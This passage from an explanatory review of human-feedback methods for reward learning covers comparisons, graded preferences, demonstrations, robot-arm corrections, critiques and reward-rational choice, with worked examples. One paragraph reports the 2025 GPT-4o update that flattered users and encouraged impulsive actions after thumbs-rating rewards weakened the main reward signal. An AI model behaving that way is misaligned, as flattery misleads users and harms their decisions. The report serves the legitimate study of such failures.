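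But the figures varied widely when Whitfill and Slocum changed how strongly training kept the chatbot close to its starting point. The method that used amounts favoured the better response in 34% to 65% of pairs, depending on the setting. It tied with the method that used choices at one setting and did better at the others. On Arena-Hard, the chatbot trained on amounts won about 50% more often than the one trained on choices, but both lost more than 90% of the time.

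### Strength from repeated choices

Defenders of comparisons can reply that the theorem assumes each editor always gives the same answer about the same pair. Real people don't, and the Bradley–Terry formula estimates the strength of their preference from how consistently they choose one option over the other. If strength and consistency were related in the same way for every prompt, the two editors' records would differ, with the city editor wavering more about the football summaries and the sports editor more about the bridge.

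The reply depends on what causes the wavering. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula follows if each person sees the true reward of a response plus a personal error, and the difference between the errors on two responses follows the same bell-like curve, the logistic distribution, for every prompt and pair.

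In practice, people also waver when a difference is hard to see, even if it is important. Suppose 99 people out of 100 prefer the answer without the spelling mistake, but only 60 out of 100 notice a wrong dose in a medical answer and prefer the correct one. The formula puts the lead at ln(99/1), or 4.6, for the spelling and ln(60/40), or 0.4, for the dose, so it would treat the spelling correction as more than eleven times as valuable. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, warn that a formula that describes people's choices badly may produce a bad estimate of their reward. They tested whether people can be led to choose more as the formula assumes.

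Whitfill and Slocum also make a weaker objection. They find that the distribution of the amounts their labellers gave has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve, which they take as evidence against Bradley–Terry. But the formula, as Sun and colleagues derive it, requires only people's errors to follow a logistic curve. It doesn't restrict how the true gaps vary from one pair to another.

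Most datasets also pose a practical difficulty because they contain only one answer per pair. *ResponseRank* tested what repeated answers would add, using a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. Its method sorts the pairs by some sign of preference strength and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the pairs ranked higher. When the sign was agreement among the four people, the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 52.6% to 55.6%. The method matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, but it needed nearly three times as many answers because it used four per pair instead of one.

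Response time could indicate the strength of a preference with no extra work from the person, since software can record it. Psychologists often model a choice as a running tally that starts halfway between two boundaries, one for each option. The tally drifts towards the better option's boundary at a speed proportional to the gap in reward, with random fluctuations, and the person answers when it reaches either boundary. A large gap therefore tends to produce a fast answer. Dividing the average choice (counted as +1 or −1) by the average response time gives a number proportional to the gap.

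*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add information when preferences are strong. That is when the extra information is most needed, because nearly all choices then favor the same option. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) introduces a loss function that keeps small errors in the model of response times from distorting the reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't always adapt to a new kind of person from examples of their choices alone, and that adding response times makes this possible.

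In the *ResponseRank* experiments on real text, sorting pairs by response time lowered the benchmark score to 47.2%, about the same as sorting them at random. The recorded times included reading long responses, answering further questions and writing justifications, so a simpler task might give a cleaner signal. Even then, a fast answer would mean only that the choice was easy, as it would be if one response had a spelling mistake and the other didn't.

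### Slightly better or much better

Another option is to keep the comparison but also ask how much better the winner is. Many datasets now record whether it is slightly better, better or significantly better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways of using these grades. For Llama 2, Meta experimented with subtracting a margin from the winner's lead in reward before applying the Bradley–Terry formula: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the reward model puts a significantly better response ahead by 3, the formula gives the same result as for a tie, so training keeps widening the gap. The HelpSteer2 team instead multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the grade, so that strong preferences count for more.

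The designer chooses these numbers, and nobody has established that "significantly better" means three times as much as "slightly better". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still spaces the grades equally by default.

Afsharrad and colleagues let the data decide. They divide the possible leads in reward into bands, one for each grade, and learn the cut points between the bands together with the reward model. If a grade's band runs from c₁ to c₂ and the lead is d, then

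P(that grade) = S(c₂ − d) − S(c₁ − d), where S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If the band for "better" runs from 1 to 3 and the lead is 2, the chance of a "better" grade is S(1) − S(−1), which is 0.73 − 0.27, or 46%. Training adjusts the rewards and cut points to make the recorded grades as likely as possible.

The best version of this method had the highest overall score in seven of twelve tests against the methods with fixed numbers. On the original RewardBench, it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for plain Bradley–Terry training. When it ranked a pair wrongly, the mean gap between the two rewards was 0.5, compared with 3.8. Some of that reduction may only reflect a smaller reward scale, because the method penalises large cut points, which tends to shrink all the rewards. On unseen pairs, it predicted the exact grade on a seven-point scale 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the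 time.

It is less certain that the grades themselves made the difference. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label by one grade, the benchmark scores hardly changed. They see this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the scores depend little on the exact grade. In *ResponseRank*'s experiments, using people's own labels of "slight" or "clear" raised the score from 52.6% to 53.2%, which could easily be chance. The main scores in these benchmarks measure whether a model puts the right response first, so they are poorly suited to measuring the benefit grades are supposed to bring.

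Grades reduce the problem in the theorem but don't remove it. If both editors called both corrections "much better", their records would again be identical. Any scale with a top grade has this limit, because everything above a certain level of importance gets the same label.

But people may not need to give numbers. We could ask the editors which correction matters more, the length of the closure or the football score. The city editor would say the closure and the sports editor the score, so their records would differ. *ResponseRank* draws on a theorem that Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet published in 1955. By that theorem, if we know how a person orders the differences between options, and the options are varied enough, we can work out the person's values except for the choice of zero and unit. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem rules out relying on comparisons of responses, but not on comparisons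 of improvements, which are also choices. *ResponseRank* itself infers the order of the improvements from indirect signs rather than asking people for it.

### Comparisons across prompts

The theorem also assumes that people compare only responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason for this restriction. An annotator could also say whether a bridge summary is better than a football summary, judging each against its own prompt.

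Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses to different prompts can make labels more accurate. Two responses that one model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good, so it is hard to tell which is better. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In a simple case they work out, doubling the spread in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%.

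Experiments tested the idea with six language models and 40,000 comparisons at a time. Each reward model picked the best of 500 responses to a prompt. Those trained on comparisons across prompts picked better responses than those trained on comparisons within prompts. The advantage was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when their quality varied widely.

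However, all the labels came from a reward model, with simulated mistakes. A reward model scores every response on a single scale, so it can easily compare a bridge summary with a football summary. People may have no such scale, so someone who prefers an excellent limerick to a mediocre medical answer may mean only that the limerick is a better example of its kind.

Even a person with a perfect common scale would not always reveal the information that is missing according to the theorem. Suppose the two editors value the four summaries as follows.

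| | Football, wrong score | Bridge, wrong closure | Football, right score | Bridge, right closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City editor | −1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Sports editor | −9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both editors rank the four summaries in the same order, so they would answer every possible comparison identically, within prompts and across them. But the correct closure is worth 10 to the city editor and 2 to the sports editor, while the correct score is worth 2 to the city editor and 10 to the sports editor. If an editor had ranked both football summaries between the two bridge summaries, the closure would have to matter more to that editor than the score. So comparisons across prompts only sometimes show which improvement is larger. How often an editor's answers vary when a comparison is repeated could reveal the sizes of the differences, but only if people waver in the way the Bradley–Terry formula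 assumes.

### Live scores, sliders and thumbs

Several older and simpler methods also go beyond a choice between two outputs. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, a person watches a system and gives it positive or negative signals as it acts. The system learns to predict these signals and picks the action with the highest predicted signal. James MacGlashan and co-authors later argued that such signals depend on the system's current behavior. A trainer praises a clumsy attempt early on but stops once the system can do better, and a fixed reward function can't represent that change.

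Nils Wilde and co-authors proposed a slider in 2021. A person sees two robot trajectories and moves the slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference. Like willingness to pay, this measures the difference between two outputs and needs no score for either one alone. But willingness to pay has no upper limit, while a slider does, so a person will move it all the way over for any two very important improvements, even if one matters more. Graded comparisons of text work much like a slider with a few fixed positions.

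The simplest rating is a thumbs up or down on a single response, which chatbot users can give without seeing an alternative. KTO, a method that Kawin Ethayarajh and co-authors published in 2024, trains a language model directly on these ratings. It draws on prospect theory, a theory from psychology and economics that people weigh losses and gains differently. This kind of rating shows whether a response was acceptable, which a comparison can't, but it gives no more information about importance than a comparison does.

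Verdicts on single responses are not necessarily worse to train on than comparisons. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into one response marked as a win and one marked as a loss, and trained an ordinary classifier on the separate marks. With simulated labels, the classifier did better than Bradley–Terry when many labels were wrong, but worse when fewer than 10% were. A test with human labels would need the same people to rate and compare the same responses. NVIDIA's matched test does this, and its results are in the section on which feedback trains the better model.

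Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have since contributed to problems in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

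A thumbs down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Comparisons from the same users might not have prevented this. Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it on measures that included side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs. Some of the company's expert testers, however, had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

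## The case for demonstrations, corrections and critiques

If a language model leaves the ferry out of every summary of the bridge report, pairwise comparisons can't help, because an editor can only choose among summaries the model already produces. The editor could instead write a summary that includes the ferry, add a sentence about it to draft A, or point out that it is missing. Each of these would give the model information about a better summary than any it has produced.

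Ouyang and colleagues started from demonstrations for this reason, but those who favour richer feedback want training to rely much more on showing and explaining. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off for language models. A preference label carries a single bit of information, while a demonstration carries a whole solution but takes a lot of work to write. A critique falls in between, because a person can point out an error without fixing it.

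### Copying a demonstration and inferring its goal

The simplest use of a demonstration is to copy it, which researchers call imitation learning. A language model reads the newspaper report and the start of the editor's summary, and gives a probability to each possible next word. Training adjusts the model to minimise

loss = −ln P(the word the editor wrote next)

at every position in the summary. For a robot, the situation the arm is in takes the place of the text so far, and the person's next movement takes the place of the next word. Imitation needs no reward model, but the system learns what the demonstrator did without learning which parts of it mattered. If the editor's summaries all happen to begin with "The", the model will copy that as faithfully as it copies the facts.

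Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem for machine learning in 2000. Early methods typically describe a trajectory by a few measurable features and assume the reward is a weighted sum of them, so learning the reward means finding the weights.

Take a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee to a table. Its two features are how direct the path is and how close the cup stays to the height of the table. One simple method goes like this:

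1. Guess the weights, say 1 for directness and 0 for closeness to the table.
2. Find the path with the highest reward under those weights. Here it is a straight line through the air, which totals 10 for directness and 2 for closeness.
3. Compare it with the demonstration. The person guided the arm along a lower, less direct path, which totals 8 and 6.
4. Change each weight by a small multiple, α, of the difference between the demonstration's total and the robot's. With α at 0.1, the weight on directness falls to 0.8 and the weight on closeness rises to 0.4.
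5. Repeat until the robot's best path has about the same totals as the demonstration.

This is a simplified form of maximum margin planning, which Nathan Ratliff and co-authors published in 2006. A robot that has learned the weights can plan a path to a different table in a different room, where a robot that has only copied movements might fail.

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything explains any demonstration, because it makes every trajectory equally good. A demonstration also doesn't show whether the person kept a cup low to protect it or because their arm was tired. People make mistakes too, so later methods, such as one that Brian Ziebart and co-authors published in 2008, assume only that people choose better trajectories more often than worse ones.

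### When the demonstrator isn't good enough

Inverse reinforcement learning could in principle outperform the demonstrator, which imitation rarely can, because the system may find a better way to pursue the demonstrator's goal. But it has to infer the right goal first. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, objects that the approach relies on nearly optimal demonstrations, which people rarely give to robots. It is hard to steer an arm with many joints by remote control. If someone overshoots the cup and comes back for it, a robot that takes the demonstration literally would infer that overshooting is part of the task.

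Good demonstrations also take a lot of effort to collect. According to Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, adapting a general-purpose robot model to one new task usually takes hundreds of them.

The usual reply is to start with demonstrations and continue with comparisons. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested this on nine Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They first trained a system to imitate an expert game tester, then improved it with the clip comparisons that Christiano and colleagues had used. In some runs, they also created comparisons without human judgments by pairing clips of the system's early play with random clips from the demonstrations and always recording the demonstration as the winner.

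Combining demonstrations with only about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In *Pong* and *Enduro* it outplayed people, which even perfect imitation could not have achieved. In most runs, a computer answered the comparisons according to the game's true score.

Demonstrations mattered most in games where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, comparisons alone led to no progress, because a system that moves at random produces clips of similar quality. In *Qbert*, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 comparisons without them. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode of play, was enough for a clear improvement.

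The demonstrator's limits still affected the results. The expert played *Enduro* rather badly, and adding those demonstrations made the system worse. In *Breakout*, the expert never used the trick of tunnelling behind the wall, so labelling the expert's clips as preferred in comparisons hurt performance.

When contractors rather than the computer answered the comparisons, the results were similar in most games but clearly worse in three. The contractors favoured clips where the system seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the system ended up repeating fruitless movements that resembled exploration. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that demonstrations guide exploration more consistently than comparisons.

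Bıyık combines demonstrations and comparisons for robots. The demonstrations give the robot a rough first estimate of the reward, which it refines by generating trajectories and asking the person to choose a favourite. The person has to produce the demonstrations from scratch, but they only have to be roughly right because the robot can target its questions at the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

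However, *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) notes that a robot combining feedback sources needs either advance knowledge of the tasks a person might have in mind or a round of reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory. Both are inconvenient when a person standing next to the robot wants it to change immediately.

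### Pushing a robot arm

Someone who sees a robot carrying coffee too high above a table will probably push the arm down. Robots built to work near people usually give way to a push and then return to the path they had planned, so the person has to keep pushing. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the push as evidence about the reward. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes the method more fully.

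A push happens at one moment, but the reward belongs to a whole path. The software therefore has to work out what path the person had in mind. It bends the planned path at the point of the push, keeps both ends fixed, and changes the rest as little as it can:

intended path = planned path + μA⁻¹U

Here U is a list with the force of the push at the current moment and zero at every other moment. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the force to neighbouring moments, and μ sets how far the path bends. Suppose a push halfway along lowers the path by 10 cm at that point. With the kind of A that Losey and colleagues used, the path also drops by 5 cm at one quarter and three quarters of the way along, and the ends stay where they are. Without the spreading, the path would have an unwanted sudden dip at one point.

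The software then compares the two paths and updates each weight:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature total on the intended path − feature total on the planned path)

If closeness to the table totals 5 on the bent path and 2 on the planned one, and α is 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.3. The robot replans with the new weights while still moving, so it can keep the cup low for the rest of the journey without another push.

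This is the rule from the demonstration example, with the bent path in place of the demonstration. Losey and colleagues derive it by assuming that the intended path has a higher reward than the planned path and stays close to it. A correction therefore works like a demonstration in which the robot provides most of the path and the person changes the rest.

Corrections are more useful when the robot learns a reward from them than when it only remembers the changed path. In one simulation, a person wanted the robot to keep coffee away from a laptop. When the software only changed the path, each push had a local effect and the robot learned nothing about laptops. The robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections when the software used them to update the reward weights.

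But real pushes are imprecise. Someone who pushes a cup towards the table may also tilt it, and the rule would then teach the robot to carry cups at an angle. Losey and colleagues therefore update only the weight of the feature that changed most. In a simulation with a clumsy person, this cut the average number of moments when the person had to intervene from 5.24 to 3.56.

They also tried the method on a real robot arm. Ten people used one robot that learned from their pushes and another that gave way and then went back to its plan. They used significantly less force and spent less time pushing with the robot that learned. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other, but found it no more predictable. In a second study, with twelve people, updating one weight at a time worked better when two weights were wrong, but the results were mixed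 when only one was. Updating one weight at a time made no significant difference to people's time or force in either case.

These studies are small, and nearly all the participants had technical backgrounds. The researchers also told them what the robot should do and chose features that fitted the task. If someone pushes a cup away from a sleeping cat and the robot has no feature for cats, it will attribute the push to a feature it does have.

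The method also treats each push as independent. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method that learns from series of connected pushes instead, since people often need several to convey one point.

### Editing text

Text edits are easier to use, because the original and the edited version form a pair for the Bradley–Terry formula, with the edited version as the winner. Such a pair gives unusually clear evidence of why the winner was preferred. If an editor prefers draft B to draft A, the reason could be its accuracy, its brevity or its mention of March. When the editor changes "eighteen" to "eight" in draft A, the two versions differ by one word, so that word must be the reason. But the pair shows only that the edited version is better than the original, and the edited version can still have flaws, such as leaving out the ferry.

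Learning from corrections also assumes that the edit was an improvement. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected edits for NVIDIA, with more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries. Three to five people critiqued each response, and other people then edited it to address the critiques. At first, editors often ignored the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing, so the researchers had to send the work back. These early edits made responses shorter on average, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it.

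The bad edits turned out to be useful. Wang and colleagues had trained a model on the good edits to revise responses using critiques, but it returned about 30% of responses unchanged. They suspect this happened because human editors keep most of the original words, so a model can imitate edits fairly well by copying. They then trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on pairs in which a good edit beat either a bad edit or the untouched original, and used it to train the editing model further. After this, the editing model stopped copying, because the pairs had taught it that leaving a flawed response unchanged is a failure.

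Edits can also capture qualities that experts recognise but struggle to define, such as good prose style. In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu used expert edits of model-written prose to build a reward for writing quality. General-purpose reward models judge writing quality poorly. In *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six publicly available ones picked the better text only 53% to 59% of the time on a writing benchmark from Chakrabarty and co-authors, when guessing would give 50%. Annotators can also mark the good and bad passages and leave the rewriting to a model, as in a study by CH-Wang and co-authors described in the section on which feedback trains the better model.

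### Learning from the revision

A critique is hard to turn into a number, so Scheurer and colleagues had a language model use it to revise text instead. From a Reddit post, a summary of it and an annotator's critique of the summary, the model wrote five revised summaries. A model then estimated the probability that each revision had addressed the critique, and the method kept the revision with the highest probability. Scheurer and colleagues then trained a model to write that revision from the post alone, so each critique in effect became a demonstration that no person had to write.

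The method needs a model that can follow a critique. When the researchers asked versions of GPT-3 to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest (175 billion parameters) produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest (6.7 billion) did so 8.2% of the time. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and this requirement is much easier to meet today.

Training on up to 5,000 revisions worked at least as well as training on the same number of human-written summaries. In the best system, the model trained on revisions wrote 64 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on comparisons picked one. People preferred the result to a human-written summary about 50.8% of the time, effectively a tie. But the annotators had written those human summaries carefully, and 72% of the time people preferred them to the Reddit users' own summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues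 had used.

Wang and colleagues extended the approach by training one model to write critiques as people do and another to revise responses accordingly. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge grades the answers, this raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score from 85.0 to 87.0. Writing many drafts and critiques for each prompt and keeping the best result raised it to 92.7. The researchers then trained the original model on about 22,000 of these revised answers. It scored 88.4 without any critique or revision of its answers, which is about half of the 7.7-point gain.

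To measure how much of this was due to the critiques, Wang and colleagues trained another editing model on the same edits without them.

| | Arena-Hard (difficult prompts) | AlpacaEval (easier prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Edited without critiques | 84.5 | 67.4 |
| Edited with critiques | 86.4 | 64.4 |

On the easier prompts, the editing model did better without critiques. On the difficult ones, editing without critiques was slightly worse than leaving the responses alone, while editing with critiques improved them. That makes sense if critiques mainly help with problems that the editing model would not find by itself. But the gap on Arena-Hard is not much larger than the margin of error on each score. In a small check, human judges rated answers from the full system, with its many drafts and critiques, better than the original model's on 16 prompts, worse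 on 7 and about the same on 21.

### Learning from critiques of failed attempts

A model can become good at using critiques without improving its first attempt. Song and colleagues saw this when they rewarded a model for both its first answer and the answer it gave after reading a critique. Its first answers were about as good as those of a model that had never seen a critique. Most users want a good first answer, so Song and colleagues developed two ways to make critiques improve it.

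In the first, which they call self-distillation, the model learns to match its own second attempt. It answers a prompt, reads a critique and answers again. Training then makes the second answer more likely as a response to the original prompt alone, with

strength of the adjustment = reward of the second answer − average reward of the first answers

Suppose the model tries a puzzle eight times, getting two right at first and all eight right after reading the critiques. Training subtracts the average reward of the first answers, 0.25, from each second answer's reward of 1, so it reinforces each second answer with a strength of 0.75. The more usual method would subtract the average reward of the second answers, which is 1, so the model would learn nothing from them even though the critiques had worked perfectly. When a second answer's reward is below the average for the first answers, the strength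 is negative and the model learns to avoid that answer. Scheurer and colleagues' method, by contrast, trains only on the revisions it keeps.

The other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique that its answer will receive:

loss = −ln P(the critique, given the prompt and the answer)

Critiques are useful when the model nearly always fails. A model that solves one puzzle in a hundred earns about one reward per hundred attempts, but it receives a critique explaining what went wrong after every failed attempt.

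| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Matching second attempts | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Finding the shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Story writing (LitBench, out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were very large on puzzles and modest in mathematics, where the training and test problems came from different sources. Self-distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct.

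However, a language model with 235 billion parameters wrote all of these critiques, while the model in training had 8 billion. Some of the improvement may therefore be knowledge transferred from the larger model to the smaller one. The experiment shows that a model can learn a great deal from good critiques, but not how much it would learn from critiques written by busy people.

### Reward models that give reasons

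Human critiques can also train the reward model. A generative reward model writes a critique of two responses and then picks the better one. Developers usually reward it for picking correctly. But with only two possible answers, it will often pick correctly for bad reasons, and training then reinforces those reasons too.

Li and colleagues use human critiques to check the reasons. They trained on 60,000 pairs with a known winner, of which 12,000 came with critiques from Wang and colleagues' annotators. A large language model first broke each human critique into key points. A second model learned to write such key points from the two responses alone, so that it could also supply them for the 48,000 pairs without a critique. A third model compared the reward model's critique with the key points. If the critique covers m points correctly, misses u and gets e wrong, its score is

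q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

The two key points in the editor's critique of draft A are that the closure lasts eight months and that the draft omits the ferry. A reward model whose critique mentions only the wrong length scores 2/3, or 0.67. If the critique also includes the false claim that the draft mentions the ferry, it scores 2/4, or 0.5. The reward is 1 plus a multiple of q for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so even a good critique gets no reward if the verdict is wrong. When all the model's attempts at a pair name the wrong winner, it is given the key points, but not the right answer, and revises one of its critiques.

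A 4-billion-parameter reward model averaged 69.2 over seven benchmarks with this training, compared with 65.9 when the researchers rewarded it only for the right verdict. On the writing benchmark from Chakrabarty and co-authors, the scores were 61.2 and 56.1. With the 60,000 pairs held fixed, performance rose with each increase in the number of human critiques, from none to 12,000. A chatbot trained with the resulting reward model scored 42.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.5 for one trained with the verdict-only version.

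Training models only to imitate the human critiques worked much less well than the full method. When Li and colleagues did this with the 4-billion-parameter model, its average score fell from 62.9 to 61.4. Imitation raised a 12-billion-parameter model's score from 63.1 to 65.2, compared with 70.3 for the full method.

### The interpreter's own preferences

All these methods use a model to interpret the critique, so that model's preferences can get into the training signal. An editor who says that the ferry is missing may get back a draft with the ferry, a cheerful opening line and forty extra words. Training then reinforces all three changes, though the editor asked for only one.

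The experiments give some grounds for this worry. When people ranked the revisions, those selected by Scheurer and colleagues' model beat randomly chosen ones only 56% of the time. Picking the longest revision would have won 65% of the time, so the model was a poor judge of what people wanted. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a general-purpose model critiqued and revised its own answers. The revised answers were more than 60% longer but did no better on difficult prompts. Li and colleagues' key points also depend on how a language model interprets the human critiques.

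One way to judge a critique is by the revisions it leads to. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) have a model write five revisions in response to each critique. A judge compares each revision with the original answer twice, swapping the order to cancel out any bias towards the answer it reads first. If seven of the ten verdicts favour the revisions, the critique gets a reward of 0.7. For a critique-writing model with 7 billion parameters, this training raised the score on new prompts from 70.8% to 81.1%. Training on a judge's opinion of the critiques themselves raised it only to 72.3%.

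But the judge in Yu and colleagues' training was another language model, and a language model also assigned the final scores. A model's preferences still enter the signal, only later. The reply is much stronger when a program can run the revised code against tests, or when people compare the revisions.

Comparisons need interpretation too, since the reward model has to infer the reason for each choice. A critique states the reason. If it says that the length of a closure is wrong, for example, anyone can check whether the revision corrected the length and left the rest alone. Human interpreters are not neutral either, as Wang and colleagues found when their editors ignored the critiques.

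Scheurer and colleagues' best system limited the problem by using both critiques and comparisons. The 64 candidate summaries still depended partly on how a model interpreted the critiques, but a reward model trained on human comparisons chose among them.

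## The case for reading all feedback as choices

Each kind of feedback described so far has its own rule for turning it into a reward. A comparison goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, a push on a robot arm changes the arm's path and adjusts some reward weights, and a critique goes to a model that revises the text. A designer who wants to use them all has to decide how much each should count. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a single rule for all feedback. Because a person could always have done something else, the system can treat any feedback as a choice from a set of options and assume that people tend to choose options with a higher reward.

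A comparison is clearly a choice, because the person picks between two outputs. Switching off a robot is less obviously one, but the person could have let the robot carry on, and by stopping it they showed that they preferred a motionless robot to whatever it was about to do.

### Options and what they stand for

The choice set contains every option the person could have chosen. A reward function can score only trajectories, but some options, such as the sentence "Keep off the rug" or the press of a button, aren't trajectories. Jeon and colleagues therefore add a grounding function, which maps each option to the trajectory, or range of trajectories, it stands for.

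| Feedback | Choice set | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory the person picks |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory the person shows |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Language | Every instruction the person might have given | All the trajectories that fit the words, each equally likely |
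| Reward or punishment | Approve or disapprove | Approval: what the robot did. Disapproval: what the person had expected it to do |
| Switching off | Switch the robot off or let it run | Off: the path so far, then standing still. Letting it run: the rest of the planned path |

In the row on reward and punishment, Jeon and colleagues interpret feedback relative to what the trainer expected of the robot, rather than taking the obvious reading of approval as +1 and disapproval as −1. They did so because experiments had found that trainers judge robots this way.

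When feedback is given in language, the choice set includes the other things the person could have said, which helps a robot interpret what they did say. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by never moving. But a person who wanted that would probably have told it to stay where it was, so the robot can infer that they wanted something else. The hard part is grounding, or linking the words to the behavior that would satisfy them. To learn from an editor's remark that the ferry is missing, a system has to know which summaries would satisfy the editor, and the interpreting models in the previous section are used to determine this.

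An edit to a text can be read as a choice in two ways. It can be an ordinary comparison, in which the editor chooses the edited version over the original. Jeon and colleagues treat an improved trajectory this way. It can also be treated like a push, as a choice among all possible edits. An editor who changes "eighteen" to "eight" in draft A would then also have chosen not to add the ferry, and the system would conclude that the ferry doesn't matter much. The first reading is safer when the editor is in a hurry and may have left other problems unfixed.

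People also reveal preferences without meaning to. If a carpet is a short cut but nobody has walked on it, a new robot can infer that it should keep off too. Jeon and colleagues treat the state of a room as a choice among the states its occupants could have left it in. They also treat a designer's reward function as a choice among the functions the designer might have written, which makes it evidence about the goal rather than a definition of it.

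### The formula

The chance that a person picks option c is

P(c) = e^(β × r(c)) / (the sum of e^(β × r) over every option in the choice set)

Here r(c) is the reward of the trajectory that c stands for, or the average reward if c stands for several. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, they choose at random. As β grows, mistakes become less likely, and in the limit each choice becomes a firm constraint that the chosen option's reward is at least as high as every other option's.

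Jeon and colleagues justify the formula with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Many patterns of choice fit that fact, and the formula gives the one with maximum entropy, which is the one that assumes the least beyond it. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

To learn from a choice, the system uses Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the chance that a person with that reward function would have made the choice, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An exact calculation is often impossible because it would require summing over every summary an editor might have written. Working systems approximate the sum or look only for the most likely reward function.

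### Four routes across a room

Suppose a robot has to carry laundry to a door on the far side of a rug. Route 1 goes straight across the rug, route 2 crosses one corner, and route 3 goes around it. Route 4 ends at the sofa and never reaches the door. The robot's owner wants either to protect the rug or to get the laundry there quickly.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Route 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
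| Reward if the owner wants the rug spared | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward if the owner wants speed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The robot starts by giving each possibility a probability of 0.50, and it assumes a β of 1. It asks the owner to compare routes 1 and 3, and the owner picks route 3. An owner who wants the rug spared would pick route 3 with probability e²/(e² + e⁰) = 7.39/8.39, or 0.881. One who wants speed would pick it with probability 1/8.39, or 0.119. The robot's probability that the owner wants the rug spared therefore rises to 0.881/(0.881 + 0.119), or 0.88.

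The next table applies the same calculation to other feedback, starting from 0.50 each time. If somebody switches the robot off before it reaches the rug, it never delivers the laundry, so stopping has a reward of 0 for either owner.

| What the owner does | Chance of this if they want the rug spared | Chance of this if they want speed | New belief that they want the rug spared |
|---|---|---|---|
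| Picks route 3 over route 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.88 |
| Picks route 2 over route 4 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.50 |
| Demonstrates route 2, with all four routes open | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.50 |
| Demonstrates route 2, with a chair blocking route 3 | 0.576 | 0.245 | 0.70 |
| Switches the robot off as it sets out on route 1 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.81 |

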